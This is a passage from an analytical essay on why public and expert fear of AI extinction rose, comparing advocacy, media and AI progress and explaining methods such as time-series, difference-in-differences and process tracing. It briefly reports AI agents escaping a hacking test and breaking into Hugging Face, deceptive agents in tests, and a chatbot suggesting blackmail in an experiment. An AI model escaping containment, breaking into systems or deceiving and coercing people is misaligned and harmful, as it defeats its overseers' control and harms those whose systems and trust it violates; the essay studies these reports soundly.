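Repeated exposure could raise or lower the total, since a tenth story may add almost nothing or may persuade someone who dismissed the first nine. Conversation also matters. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from the 1940s in which conversations with respected community members influenced voters more than the mass media did. If every ten people persuaded by the coverage persuade two others, the 3.2 points become about 3.8. Conversation can also reduce the effect, when a sceptical friend talks a worried reader out of their concern.

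Modest changes to all three numbers produce very different answers:

| Assumptions | Reach | Effect | Persistence | Rise in national concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 3 points | 25% | about 0.5 points |
| Middle | 80% | 8 points | 50% | 3.2 points |
| High | 90% | 15 points | 75% | about 10 points |

The high estimate is more than twenty times the low one, and existing experiments can't rule out either. National polls don't narrow the range much, because YouGov's series on extinction began after coverage had started to surge.

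## Would people have worried about the technology without any campaign?

Concern may have grown simply because AI changed. It became able to do things that only people could do before, and in 2026 it broke into other companies' computers. If that is what worried people, concern would have risen much as it did even if no donor, campaigner or author had mentioned extinction.

The timing of the first rise fits this explanation well. Pew's measure of general concern was almost flat until December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and then rose by 14 points in eight months. However, those months also included the open letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction, so the polls can't separate the product's effect from that of the warnings. The warnings were also partly a response to the product. The open letter was about systems more powerful than GPT-4 and would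 not have been written without that model, but ChatGPT's existence didn't depend on the letter.

Later trends fit less well with the idea that concern simply follows capability, which predicts that both general concern and fear of extinction should have kept rising. AI kept improving, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults were using chatbots by June 2026, a substantial increase. Yet Pew's measure of concern stayed between 50% and 52% for three years, and fear of extinction fell during 2024.

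One possible reply is that people react to surprises. ChatGPT was a shock, while each later model was an improvement on something familiar. This would explain the lull, but it is hard to test unless someone can predict which advances will surprise people.

### Chess and Go

Machines had beaten people at difficult tasks before without causing much lasting fear. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, in March 2016. The New York Times mentioned loss of control of AI so rarely between 1986 and 2016 that any burst of such stories after Deep Blue's win must have been small. In early 2022, six years after AlphaGo's win, few Britons picked robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction, so any alarm that win caused did not last.

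These machines could do very little else. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) noted that Deep Blue "could not beat a three-year-old at tic-tac-toe". Few people played against either machine, whereas anyone could try ChatGPT and get an answer in ordinary language. People may therefore have been frightened in 2023 because the machine could do many things and they could test it themselves.

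AlphaGo is the more useful comparison because the arguments about extinction were widely available by 2016. *Superintelligence* had been out for well over a year, and Musk and Hawking had warned about AI. The arguments and an impressive but narrow machine were evidently not enough to worry most people.

### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both say that advances in AI changed their minds, and both had met the argument about extinction years earlier.

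Hinton talked with Bostrom at the Royal Society in London in 2015. When The New Yorker's reporter asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton replied that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he didn't expect AI to arrive before 2070. So he accepted a central part of the argument for AI risk about eight years before he raised the alarm, but lacked a reason to think it urgent.

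Geoffrey Hinton has since explained the change in two ways. In The Spectator's 2023 piece *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*, he says he had "always kind of ignored" the existential threat, and was then shocked that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny.

Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024) gives the other version. In early 2023 Hinton was trying to work out how analog computers could run language models on 30 watts, roughly what a brain uses, instead of megawatts. The work convinced him that digital computers have an advantage that brains lack. Many identical copies of a model can each study different data and then combine the changes to their connections, so that every copy learns what the others learned. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which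 is far slower.

Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton made the same argument about copies at a conference two days after the New York Times published his interview, so this second version isn't a later invention. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that ChatGPT changed things for the general public but that the advantages of digital intelligence changed them for him.

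Both versions may be true, since the joke could have made him take digital intelligence more seriously. But people had been able to copy neural networks for as long as the networks had run on digital computers. Copying now mattered because the models had become good enough, so both versions depend on progress in AI.

By Hinton's account, the technology changed his beliefs about AI risk, but other researchers also influenced his decision to go public. Around March 2023 he began talking to other people who feared extinction, including his University of Toronto colleague Roger Grosse, and they encouraged him to speak out. Grosse had changed his own assessment too. He told the New Statesman that AI had seemed to move slowly for most of his 17-year career, but that it was no longer reasonable to dismiss the risks out of hand.

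Bengio read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but carried on as before, because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* describes how he looked for ChatGPT's failures when it came out, then became more and more impressed over a month or two. GPT-4 was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had spent years trying to build. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed the open letter and began reading more about AI safety.

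Bengio had read Russell's argument before ChatGPT came out but changed his priorities only afterwards, which is good evidence that the argument alone was not enough to change them. But this doesn't show that ChatGPT would have been enough without the argument, because someone who had never heard of the danger might have seen only a very good chatbot.

Self-reports like these can also mislead. People remember a striking event more easily than a gradual influence, and scientists may prefer to credit evidence, rather than colleagues, for changing their minds. Accounts can also change when others retell them. Time reported that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction when he encountered ChatGPT, which sounds more sudden than the process he describes. Bengio acknowledges that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking.

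Journalists are also more likely to ask researchers who changed their minds for their stories than those who didn't, so Hinton and Bengio may be unusual among AI researchers in how far they moved. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, had access to the same systems and knew the same arguments, but he isn't alarmed. According to Hinton, LeCun thinks a cat is more intelligent than current AI. The median estimate of the risk in the AI Impacts surveys didn't change after ChatGPT.

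### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't realise for days that its own agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (Stimson, 2026). In the following weeks, other AI companies disclosed that their models had also entered outside systems during tests.

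The Existential Risk Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI, the "rogue AI summer" and heavy media attention caused the latest rise in awareness. It offers this as an impression, since its surveys didn't ask people why they named AI.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most people in its focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in. The groups, held in late July and August, were made up of conservative and liberal men and women who rated messages about AI. There seems to be no national figure, and focus groups are too small to provide one. But if fewer than half of Americans had heard of the break-in, it could explain the whole ten-point rise in awareness only if more than a fifth of those who had heard started naming AI because of it. That would be a very large effect for one news story. The break-in could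 still explain part of the rise, especially if the Observatory's online respondents follow technology news closely.

Much of the second rise in concern also came before the incidents in July. YouGov's figure for fear of extinction had risen back to 45% by April. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in the year to March, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. The July incidents can't have caused either change, though earlier advances in AI might have.

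Even the alarm in September barely changed some measures of public opinion. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% of respondents said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The margin of error was three points, so the change could be due to chance. In the same poll, 69% had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast in October. They may have been reacting to the technology, what the companies had said about it, or both.

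Incidents may also make people more receptive to warnings. Lambert thinks that years of warnings about AI risk had little effect because the public wasn't receptive, and that the break-in and AI's mathematical results changed this before Coxon resigned.

In July, Engagious tried to make catastrophic risks plausible to its focus groups by citing warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. This worked fairly well with liberals but not with conservatives. In August, the firm replaced those warnings with a simple account of the break-in. The danger then seemed much more real to participants, and many were horrified. The comparison isn't a proper experiment, because the firm also changed other parts of the script and didn't assign people to the two versions at random. Still, the result suggests that an incident can persuade people who distrust warnings from company leaders.

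### Who explains what an incident means?

The participants heard about the break-in from a script written to build support for safety rules, and other people drew quite different lessons from the same event.

*OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attack reached four accounts and that some researchers called it noisy, old-school and stoppable. That makes it sound like an ordinary computer security failure. In Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that machines going rogue is the wrong story and distracts from the real problem. *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected such attacks to become more common as models with hacking skills spread, a forecast someone could accept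 while worrying only about cyberattacks.

People need a further argument to conclude from a break-in that AI might cause extinction. One such argument is that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others had been making that argument for years, so people could already draw on it when the agents escaped.

Even experts have to interpret advances in AI, and their interpretations differ. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that it would take at least twenty years for a machine to describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told The New Yorker that the captions were automatic associations and that the system didn't understand what it saw. Russell, by contrast, cited unexpected progress as a reason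 to take the risk seriously.

Safety organisations also affect which incidents become public and how much people learn about them. Britain's AI Security Institute found deceptive agents in its own tests, and the story about an Anthropic chatbot suggesting blackmail came from an experiment. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in the donor-funded Redwood Research. If nobody had already been worried about loss of control, there would probably have been fewer tests and less detailed investigations. But no test can reveal an ability that a model doesn't have, and someone would probably have noticed a large break-in eventually.

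The frightening interpretation doesn't have to come from campaigners, either. When Engagious's participants heard about the break-in, they mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, which may have prompted them. Still, people who have seen these films could well think of a machine takeover without help from a safety organisation. Films alone don't explain when concern grew, because people had already seen most of them when AlphaGo won.

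A survey experiment could estimate how much the explanation adds. One randomly assigned group would read a bare report of the break-in, a second would read the same report with a safety researcher's explanation, and a third would read about something else. The difference in concern between the first and third groups would be the effect of the incident, and the difference between the first two would be the effect of the explanation. People in the first group might still draw on what campaigners told them years earlier, in which case the experiment would understate the campaigners' contribution.

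### Do worries about jobs and data centres spill over?

People who dislike AI because it threatens their jobs or raises their electricity bills may become more willing to believe that it could kill them. If so, fear of extinction could grow without a campaign about it or new evidence of the danger.

Worries about work and about extinction have moved in similar ways. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 24% of workers were worried that AI would make their own job obsolete in 2023, 21% in 2025 and 30% in 2026. Fear of extinction, as measured by YouGov, also fell and then recovered, but it did not rise above its 2023 level. However, there are only three readings, and progress in AI could have raised both worries separately.

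Comparing age groups gives less reason to believe in spillover. The first four rows of the table come from the Pew Research Center, and the last is from YouGov's spring 2026 poll.

| | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, 2024 | 61% | 58% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, 2026 | 73% | 63% |
| More concerned than excited about AI, 2024 | 39% | 59% |
| More concerned than excited about AI, 2026 | 55% | 59% |
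| Concerned that AI will end the human race, 2026 | 43% | 44% (over 65) |

Young adults have become much more pessimistic about jobs and about AI in general, but they are no more afraid of extinction than older people. This is only weak evidence against the idea that such pessimism spills over into fear of extinction, because young adults may have started out less afraid than older people and then caught up.

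The first round of Engagious's focus groups also counts against it. The firm raised jobs, data centres and harm to children first, hoping those worries would make catastrophic risks more believable. Conservatives were convinced only in the second round, when the firm added the break-in.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly could provide better evidence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in early 2026 and again that summer. If researchers asked a panel like this about both jobs and extinction over several waves, they could check whether people who became more worried about jobs later became more worried about extinction. A frightening news story between interviews could still raise both worries.

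Data centres offer a cleaner test, because a plan to build one gives local people no new information about the chance of extinction. Researchers could compare people who learn of a planned data centre nearby with people in similar places who don't. If fear of extinction rose by six points in the first group and four in the second, the extra two points would suggest spillover. The result would be harder to interpret if local campaigners also used the dispute to talk about extinction.

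### Other countries and heavy users

If the technology itself causes the worry, people in countries with similar AI products but little advocacy should be about as worried as Americans. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries surveyed, which is some evidence that the technology isn't the whole explanation. But Pew asked about AI in daily life, and countries also differ in how much people use AI, how far they trust their governments and how they expect AI to affect their jobs. A fair test would compare concern about extinction in countries with similar use of AI but different amounts of advocacy.

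People who know AI well might be more afraid of it because they see what it can do. The gap YouGov found in 2023 between regular users and people who never used AI fits this idea. But in a March 2026 YouGov survey, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry feared that a technology would end the human race, about the same as the 41% among all Americans. Using AI may show people both its abilities and its mistakes, and it can also make the technology less strange to them.

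The change in party attitudes is harder to explain by the technology alone. Democrats and Republicans have access to the same chatbots and lived through the same incidents. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while among Republicans it rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence barely changed. The parties more likely moved in opposite directions because they were listening to different people, including a Republican president who favoured the industry, than because they had different experiences with AI.

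## Which methods can separate one source from the others?

ChatGPT, the open letter and a burst of alarming headlines all came within about six months. In 2026 the break-ins, Coxon's resignation and the White House's attacks on "doomers" happened within three months. A national trend can't show which of these raised or lowered concern. Researchers need to estimate Y(without the source), the level concern would have reached without a given source. Survey experiments can do this for a single message, but nobody can randomise ChatGPT or ten years of donations. Other methods rely on an earlier trend, a comparison group or dated documents.

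### Looking for a break in a trend

In an interrupted time series, the stand-in is the trend before an event. Researchers ask the same question many times before and after, fit a line to the earlier answers, extend it past the event and compare it with what people went on to say. The usual equation is

y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D + error.

Here y is the share of people worried at time t, T is the date of the event, and D is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The coefficient a is the starting level, b is the trend before the event, c is the jump at the event, and d is the change in slope afterwards. The estimated effect at any later date t is c + d(t − T).

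Suppose 30% of people are worried at first, and the share rises by half a point a month. After 12 months it would be 36%, but a frightening event pushes it to 41%, and from then on it grows by only 0.2 points a month. The jump c is 5 points, and the change in slope d is −0.3 points a month. Six months after the event, the effect is 5 − 0.3 × 6 = 3.2 points, and after about 17 months it is gone, so an event like this makes people worry sooner without raising the level that worry eventually reaches.

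The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the same time. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, but the lack of data is a more basic problem. The equation has four unknowns, so estimating them requires at least two readings on each side of the event, and several more to tell a break from noise. Before ChatGPT's release, Pew had asked its question about concern and excitement only once, and the American series on extinction had not begun. Our World in Data follows two recurring YouGov surveys, on job automation and on whether robots will surpass human intelligence, but each has new results only twice a year. At that pace, collecting six readings before an event takes two and a half years.

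With so few readings, the estimated change in opinion depends on the baseline. Gallup (2026) found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The 2026 figure is 8 points higher than the 2025 figure but 1 point lower than the 2023 one. A straight line through the first two figures would have predicted 26.5% for 2026, 12.5 points below the actual result.

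The method also needs a date T, such as the day of a product launch or a resignation. Donations that build up over ten years have no such date, and neither does the slow spread of an idea through books and forums.

### Did Coxon's resignation move the polls?

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos had been asking Americans about AI's effect on society since March 2026, so their polls covered the periods before and after Coxon's thread of September 8. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 39% of 1,277 adults called the effect negative in a poll that ended on September 20, compared with 36% in August.

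Lange doesn't give the size of the August sample, but a political poll that Ipsos (2026) ran for Reuters on August 21–24 had 1,215 respondents, so it is reasonable to assume a similar number. With 1,277 people in each wave, the standard error of the change is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. The 95% interval is 3 ± 3.75, which runs from about −1 to +7. The two polls are compatible with a slight fall, no change or a large rise, so they can't show that Coxon had an effect.

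They were also unlikely to detect a modest one. If opinion really had become three points more negative, two polls of this size would have had only about a 35% chance of finding a statistically significant change. Researchers usually want at least 80%. The number of people they would need in each wave is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.36 × 0.64 + 0.39 × 0.61) / 0.03² ≈ 4,100.

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Even Pew's 2026 survey on AI, with 3,488 adults, is smaller than the required 4,100. Weighting raises the requirement further. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer poll on AI, weighting and other design features multiplied the variance by 1.67, and the same increase here would raise the required sample to about 6,800.

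Interviewing the same people twice requires a much smaller sample than interviewing new people each time. Most people's answers change little from month to month, so much of the chance variation cancels out. If the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.7, the required sample falls by 70%, from 4,100 to about 1,230 before weighting. Annenberg already has a panel of about that size. But repeated questions about AI may make panel members pay more attention to it than other people do.

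Lange also reports that 39% was the highest share since March, but this adds little evidence that opinion changed. If Reuters and Ipsos asked every month and opinion stayed the same, the newest of the seven readings would still be the highest one time in seven.

A larger sample would not have isolated Coxon's contribution. Between the August and September polls, Amodei called for a slowdown, people on X discussed an AI system's mathematical discoveries, Trump called the danger a hoax and officials attacked effective altruism. Some of these events probably raised concern, and some may have lowered it. The change from August to September combines their effects with Coxon's and any trend already under way. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* covered Gallup's eight-point rise before Coxon resigned. If the Reuters measure had been rising at the same pace, about 0.7 points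 of its three-point increase would have happened without him.

Daily polling could have separated the effect of Coxon's thread from that of Trump's remark six days later. It could not have separated the thread's effect from that of Coxon's colleagues' support, which began within hours. Coxon posted on the evening of September 8, Pacific time, according to paddo, and Stanciuc's article, published at about 12:30 a.m. Pacific time, already included Evan Hubinger's reply.

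The question wasn't about extinction, either. Reuters and Ipsos had asked a more relevant one in an earlier poll, in which 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). Repeating that question in August and September 2026 would have come closer to measuring the fear Coxon expressed.

### Comparing people whom the source did and didn't reach

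When several things happen at once, a comparison group can help. In a difference-in-differences study, researchers measure concern in a group that the source reached and in another that it didn't, both before and after:

effect = (change in the group it reached) − (change in the other group).

Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a new model that everyone can use, doesn't change the estimate. The two groups don't have to start at the same level, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the source. Researchers can partly test this by seeing whether the groups changed by the same amount in earlier years.

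Sacks's comparison of the United States with China gives quite a different result in this form. Between late 2021 and the survey he cited, the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms rose by four points in the United States and five in China, a difference of 4 − 5 = −1. Relative to China, American opinion became one point less favourable while safety donors were spending heavily, a much smaller difference than the 44-point gap he emphasised. This doesn't rule out donor influence, because any effect the donors had before late 2021 is already in the first survey. China is also still a poor comparison group.

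An analyst can easily choose a comparison group that only looks untouched. In YouGov's polls, worry about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 and fell by one among conservatives, so the difference in differences is 20 points. Someone who thought that safety campaigns had reached only liberals might credit the campaigns with all 20. But conservatives had heard a Republican president dismiss the danger. If worry among conservatives would otherwise have risen by nine points, ten of the 20 points come from whatever held their worry down.

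The best comparisons are between people who were exposed to a source and people who weren't because of where they happened to live. King (2018) gave two examples from television research in a lecture entitled *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. Fox News became available in some towns earlier than in others, and hills blocked a new transmitter's signal for some of the homes near it. There is no such comparison for ChatGPT or Coxon's thread, because people everywhere could see them at once.

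Campaigners could create such a comparison by advertising in a random half of television markets. Clips would still reach the other half online, which would make the estimate too low. If the advertisements raised worry by six points where they ran and by two points elsewhere, the estimate would be four points instead of six. The study would also be expensive because it subtracts one uncertain change from another, which requires large samples. Detecting a three-point effect would take about 8,200 people in each of four samples, or some 33,000 interviews, before allowing for weighting.

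### Building a comparison country

Sometimes only one country or state experiences an event and no single other place resembles it. Researchers can then construct a synthetic control, a weighted average of several places that matches the affected one in the years before. The effect at time t is

Y₁ − (w₂Y₂ + w₃Y₃ + …),

where Y₁ is concern in the affected country, the other Ys are concern elsewhere, and the weights w are zero or more and add up to 1.

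In an invented example, 42% of people in the affected country are worried before the event, compared with 30% in country A and 50% in country B. Weighting A by 0.4 and B by 0.6 gives a synthetic country that also starts at 42%. A year after the event, worry is at 36% in A and 52% in B, so the synthetic country is at 0.4 × 36 + 0.6 × 52 = 45.6%. If worry in the real country has reached 50%, the estimated effect is 4.4 percentage points.

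A match in a single year is very weak evidence, since many sets of weights could produce it by luck. A convincing study needs a close match over many earlier readings. Researchers also repeat the calculation for every comparison country, as if it were the affected one. If the affected country's gap is the largest among 20 countries, a gap that extreme would arise by chance about one time in 20.

The method assumes that the weights that matched the countries before the event would have kept matching them without it, and that the event didn't affect the comparison countries. Pew has asked about AI in 25 countries, which provides comparisons for general attitudes, but few countries have even two readings of the same question about fear of extinction. American events also reach the comparison countries, particularly English-speaking ones, because Britons and Canadians read the same posts and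 watch the same videos. The method is therefore most promising for studying law. For example, safety bills in an American state where campaigners were unusually active could be compared with those in a weighted combination of other states.

### What moved opinion on climate change

Climate researchers have tried to compare several sources at once to explain why American concern about the climate rose and fell between 2004 and 2010. According to The Journalist's Resource, the share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about global warming was 26% in 2004, 41% in 2007 and 28% in 2010, although scientific opinion barely changed.

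*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of concern from 2002 to 2010, giving 36 readings. Different pollsters ask different questions, so the paper used a method developed by the political scientist James Stimson, which essentially compares answers to each question only with earlier answers to the same question. If one question goes from 40% to 44% and another from 60% to 63%, the relative increases are 10% and 5%. These can be averaged to give 7.5%, even though the levels can't be compared.

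They then related this measure to extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, cues from political elites, and advocacy for and against action. In simplified form, the model is

concern = β₀ + β₁(weather) + β₂(science) + β₃(media) + β₄(elites) + β₅(advocacy) + error,

where each β is the change in concern that goes with a one-unit change in that factor while the others stay the same. Brulle and colleagues found that weather extremes had no effect on national opinion and that scientific information had very little. Mobilisation by elites and advocacy groups was critical. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, the researchers concluded that a communication strategy based only on education was unlikely to raise concern.

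AI has rough equivalents of all five factors, with break-outs and other incidents in place of weather, but their effects may not be the same. A heatwave affects some regions and is easy to dismiss as ordinary weather, whereas the attack on Hugging Face had no ordinary precedent. A study of AI would have to estimate the effects again, and it would run into several problems.

Stimson's method would help with the differences in wording and answer options that Roser describes, but it assumes that all the questions reflect one underlying mood. That seems false for AI, because unprompted awareness and concern have moved so differently. Separate series for awareness, fear of extinction and general dislike would each have far fewer than 36 readings.

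Public concern can also influence the sources being measured. Senators took up Coxon's warning partly because voters were already talking about it, so a regression could wrongly count the senators' response as a cause of that concern. Holding media coverage constant creates a different error. If a senator's speech raises concern mainly because newspapers report it, comparing quarters with equal coverage leaves out most of the speech's effect.

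The hardest problem is that AI progress, donations, campaigns and coverage have all grown together. When the other factors predict 90% of the variation in donations, the standard error of the estimated effect of donations is √(1 / (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 3.2 times what it would be if donations were unrelated to those factors. The confidence interval from a regression would be so wide that it would be consistent with both Sacks's view of donors' influence and his critics' view.

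### Tossing a coin for the week of publication

In the study behind King's lecture, King, Schneer and White (2017) avoided most of these problems by randomising when news appeared. They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets after nearly five years of negotiation, and 33 of them took part in the main experiment.

For each round, the researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate, and a group of two to five outlets agreed to prepare articles on a subject within it. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and chose at random which of the two would get the articles. In the other week, the outlets carried on as usual. The estimated effect was the average, over 35 such pairs, of

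(posts on the policy area in the publication week) − (posts in the other week).

Breaking news, elections and the general drift of opinion can't bias this comparison systematically, because they have no connection with the random choice.

King and colleagues found that the articles increased Twitter discussion of the policy area by 19.4% on the first day. Over the week they added 13,166 posts, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's volume or 10.4% of a normal week's. The effect faded to about zero by the sixth day and was similar for Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and all regions. The balance of opinion in the posts also shifted 2.3 percentage points towards the view the articles expressed.

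This is strong evidence that a few small outlets can change what Americans talk about, but weaker evidence that they change opinions. The 2.3-point shift could have come from people who already agreed with the articles and now had a reason to speak up, so the study is more informative about awareness of AI risk than about concern. It is also weak evidence about sudden alarms like that of September 2026, because the articles had to stay publishable for several weeks and the researchers preferred weeks with little other news. They did examine some surprise stories in The New York Times without randomising them, and one, on fracking and drinking water, coincided with a one-day jump of more than 300% in discussion of water quality.

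A funder could copy the design for AI at modest cost. The Future of Life Institute, which already pays for dozens of media projects, could ask creators to finish their videos early, choose the week of release at random, and ask a new sample of people the Existential Risk Observatory's open question every week. This would measure the effect of one batch of videos over a week, but not the effect of ten years of warnings.

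### Asking people what brought them into the field

National polls do little to explain why a few hundred people took up work on AI risk. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that the number working on it full time grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, and credits much of the growth to active recruitment and training. But 80,000 Hours gives career advice and recommends this kind of recruitment as a job, so it isn't a neutral judge. Public interest in AI also grew enormously over those eight years, which may explain some of the increase.

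The obvious method is to ask the people who joined. The largest detailed surveys of this kind appear to be two that Coefficient Giving ran in 2020 and 2023. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, they covered low hundreds of people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI laboratories and policy organisations. A comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* mentions a smaller survey, in which 70 people said which arguments about AI risk had persuaded them.

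Coefficient Giving designed its surveys partly to evaluate its own grants. Rose, who worked on the 2020 survey, explained that it focused on people who had probably been influenced fairly recently, because the funder wanted to know what was working at the time. That focus makes sense for choosing the next grant, but it will understate the influence of early writers such as Yudkowsky. Some respondents may also have depended on the funder for their salaries, which would have given them a reason to speak well of programmes it supported.

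People also misremember, and may reorder events to make a neater story. Fellowships' saved application forms, along with dated forum posts and emails, may therefore be better evidence than a survey conducted ten years later.

A survey of only people who joined the AI safety field can't show how many joined because of a particular book, even if they remember perfectly. For example, if 1,000 students read *Superintelligence* and 1,000 similar students don't, 30 of the readers and 20 of the others might go on to work on AI safety. A survey of those 50 would show that 60% had read the book, so it might seem responsible for 30 careers. But it added only ten, because 20 of the readers would have joined without it. If there were instead 1,500 readers, of whom 30 joined, and 1,000 others, of whom 20 joined, the survey would show the same 60%, even though 2% of each group joined and the book made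 no difference. Distinguishing these cases requires data on people who didn't join.

Lists of conference authors are a good place to find such people. AI Impacts used them, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that roughly 40% of its respondents saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The other 60% or so have presumably come across some of the same books and arguments. Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of them what they had read and why it left them less worried.

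Researchers are difficult to reach. Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, invited authors from major conferences to paid interviews and didn't mention AI safety in the invitation, to avoid attracting only people who cared about it. Usually fewer than 5% replied, and Gates thought the sample leaned towards friendly people with time to spare. Interviews can still record a change of mind as it happens. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes such interviews. Researchers said at the end whether they had changed their minds about anything, and the interviewer emailed them five or six months later to ask about lasting effects.

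### Following a phrase

Texts can show how an idea spread even when nobody remembers where they got it. The researcher picks a distinctive phrase or argument, searches for every early use, orders the uses by date and looks for contact between the writers. The method assumes that two people are unlikely to invent the same phrase or argument separately. That assumption is safe for von der Leyen's speech of September 2023, which repeated a whole sentence from the Center for AI Safety's statement, and fairly safe for "Friendly AI" in Selman's slides. It fails for the bare idea that clever machines might take over, which writers have thought of repeatedly since Butler. A shared mistake can be the best clue, because two people rarely make the same odd error independently.

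Citations are easier to count but harder to interpret, because scholars cite books they disagree with or have barely read, and they leave out the conversations that got them interested. Even when copying is certain, it shows only that an idea passed from one person to another. Without the Center's sentence, von der Leyen might have given much the same warning in other words.

### Testing a story about one decision

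Process tracing tests rival causal explanations of a single case. The researcher writes down each explanation, lists what else should be true if it is correct, and looks for that evidence in documents, dates and testimony.

Two sorts of evidence are especially useful. Necessary evidence has to exist if the story is true, so its absence nearly rules the story out. Political scientists call looking for it a hoop test, because the story must jump through the hoop to survive. Distinctive evidence would be very surprising unless the story were true, and finding it is a smoking-gun test. Bayes' rule covers both:

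odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false).

The table shows how different findings could change the probability that Altman would not have co-founded OpenAI without *Superintelligence*. It starts at 50% and applies one finding at a time. All the probabilities are invented.

| Finding | Chance of it if the claim is true | Chance of it if the claim is false | Chance that the claim is true afterwards |
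|---|---|---|---|
| He read the book before OpenAI's founding | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| He read it only afterwards | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| A 2015 email says the book decided him | 20% | 1% | 95% |
| A search finds no such email | 80% | 99% | 45% |

Altman's 2015 blog post makes it clear that he had read the book by then, so the claim passes the hoop test. But many people in Silicon Valley had read it too, so passing makes the claim only somewhat more likely. The email would nearly prove the claim, but failing to find it would be only weak evidence against the claim, because most people don't write down why they decide things.

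Real cases vary widely by this standard. Open Philanthropy's chief executive said that *Superintelligence* helped convince him, which is close to a smoking gun that the book influenced the funder. The allegation that effective altruists planned the push for a slowdown before the Hugging Face attack rests on timing and connections, which are neither necessary nor distinctive. A draft of the AI Kill Switch Act from before July 21 would be distinctive evidence of planning, but it wouldn't show who was responsible.

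Process tracing fails when the documents are missing or when one side chose which to keep. Lawsuits help because courts can force people to hand over messages they never meant to publish, as happened in Musk's suit against OpenAI. The probabilities are also matters of judgement, so two researchers can read the same email differently. If several findings all come from one source, such as three articles based on the same interview, multiplying their ratios exaggerates the evidence. A researcher may also establish that two causes were both necessary without learning how to split the credit between them, which Shapley values are designed to do.

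### Matching the method to the outcome

Public awareness can change within days, and a campaign can often choose when to seek attention. A law may depend on a few officials who act once, so there is no trend to study.

| Outcome | Most suitable method | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Public awareness | Random timing of stories or videos, with an open question every week | Misses slow effects, and needs large weekly samples |
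| Public concern | A panel interviewed monthly, plus campaigns in randomly chosen regions | National news reaches every region, and events overlap |
| Researchers' beliefs | Repeated surveys of conference authors, including those who aren't worried, checked against dated statements | Few people reply, and memories are unreliable |
| Political action | Process tracing, plus comparisons between states or between legislators briefed earlier and later | Key documents are private, and similar cases are few |

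## How should credit be divided when several sources were needed?

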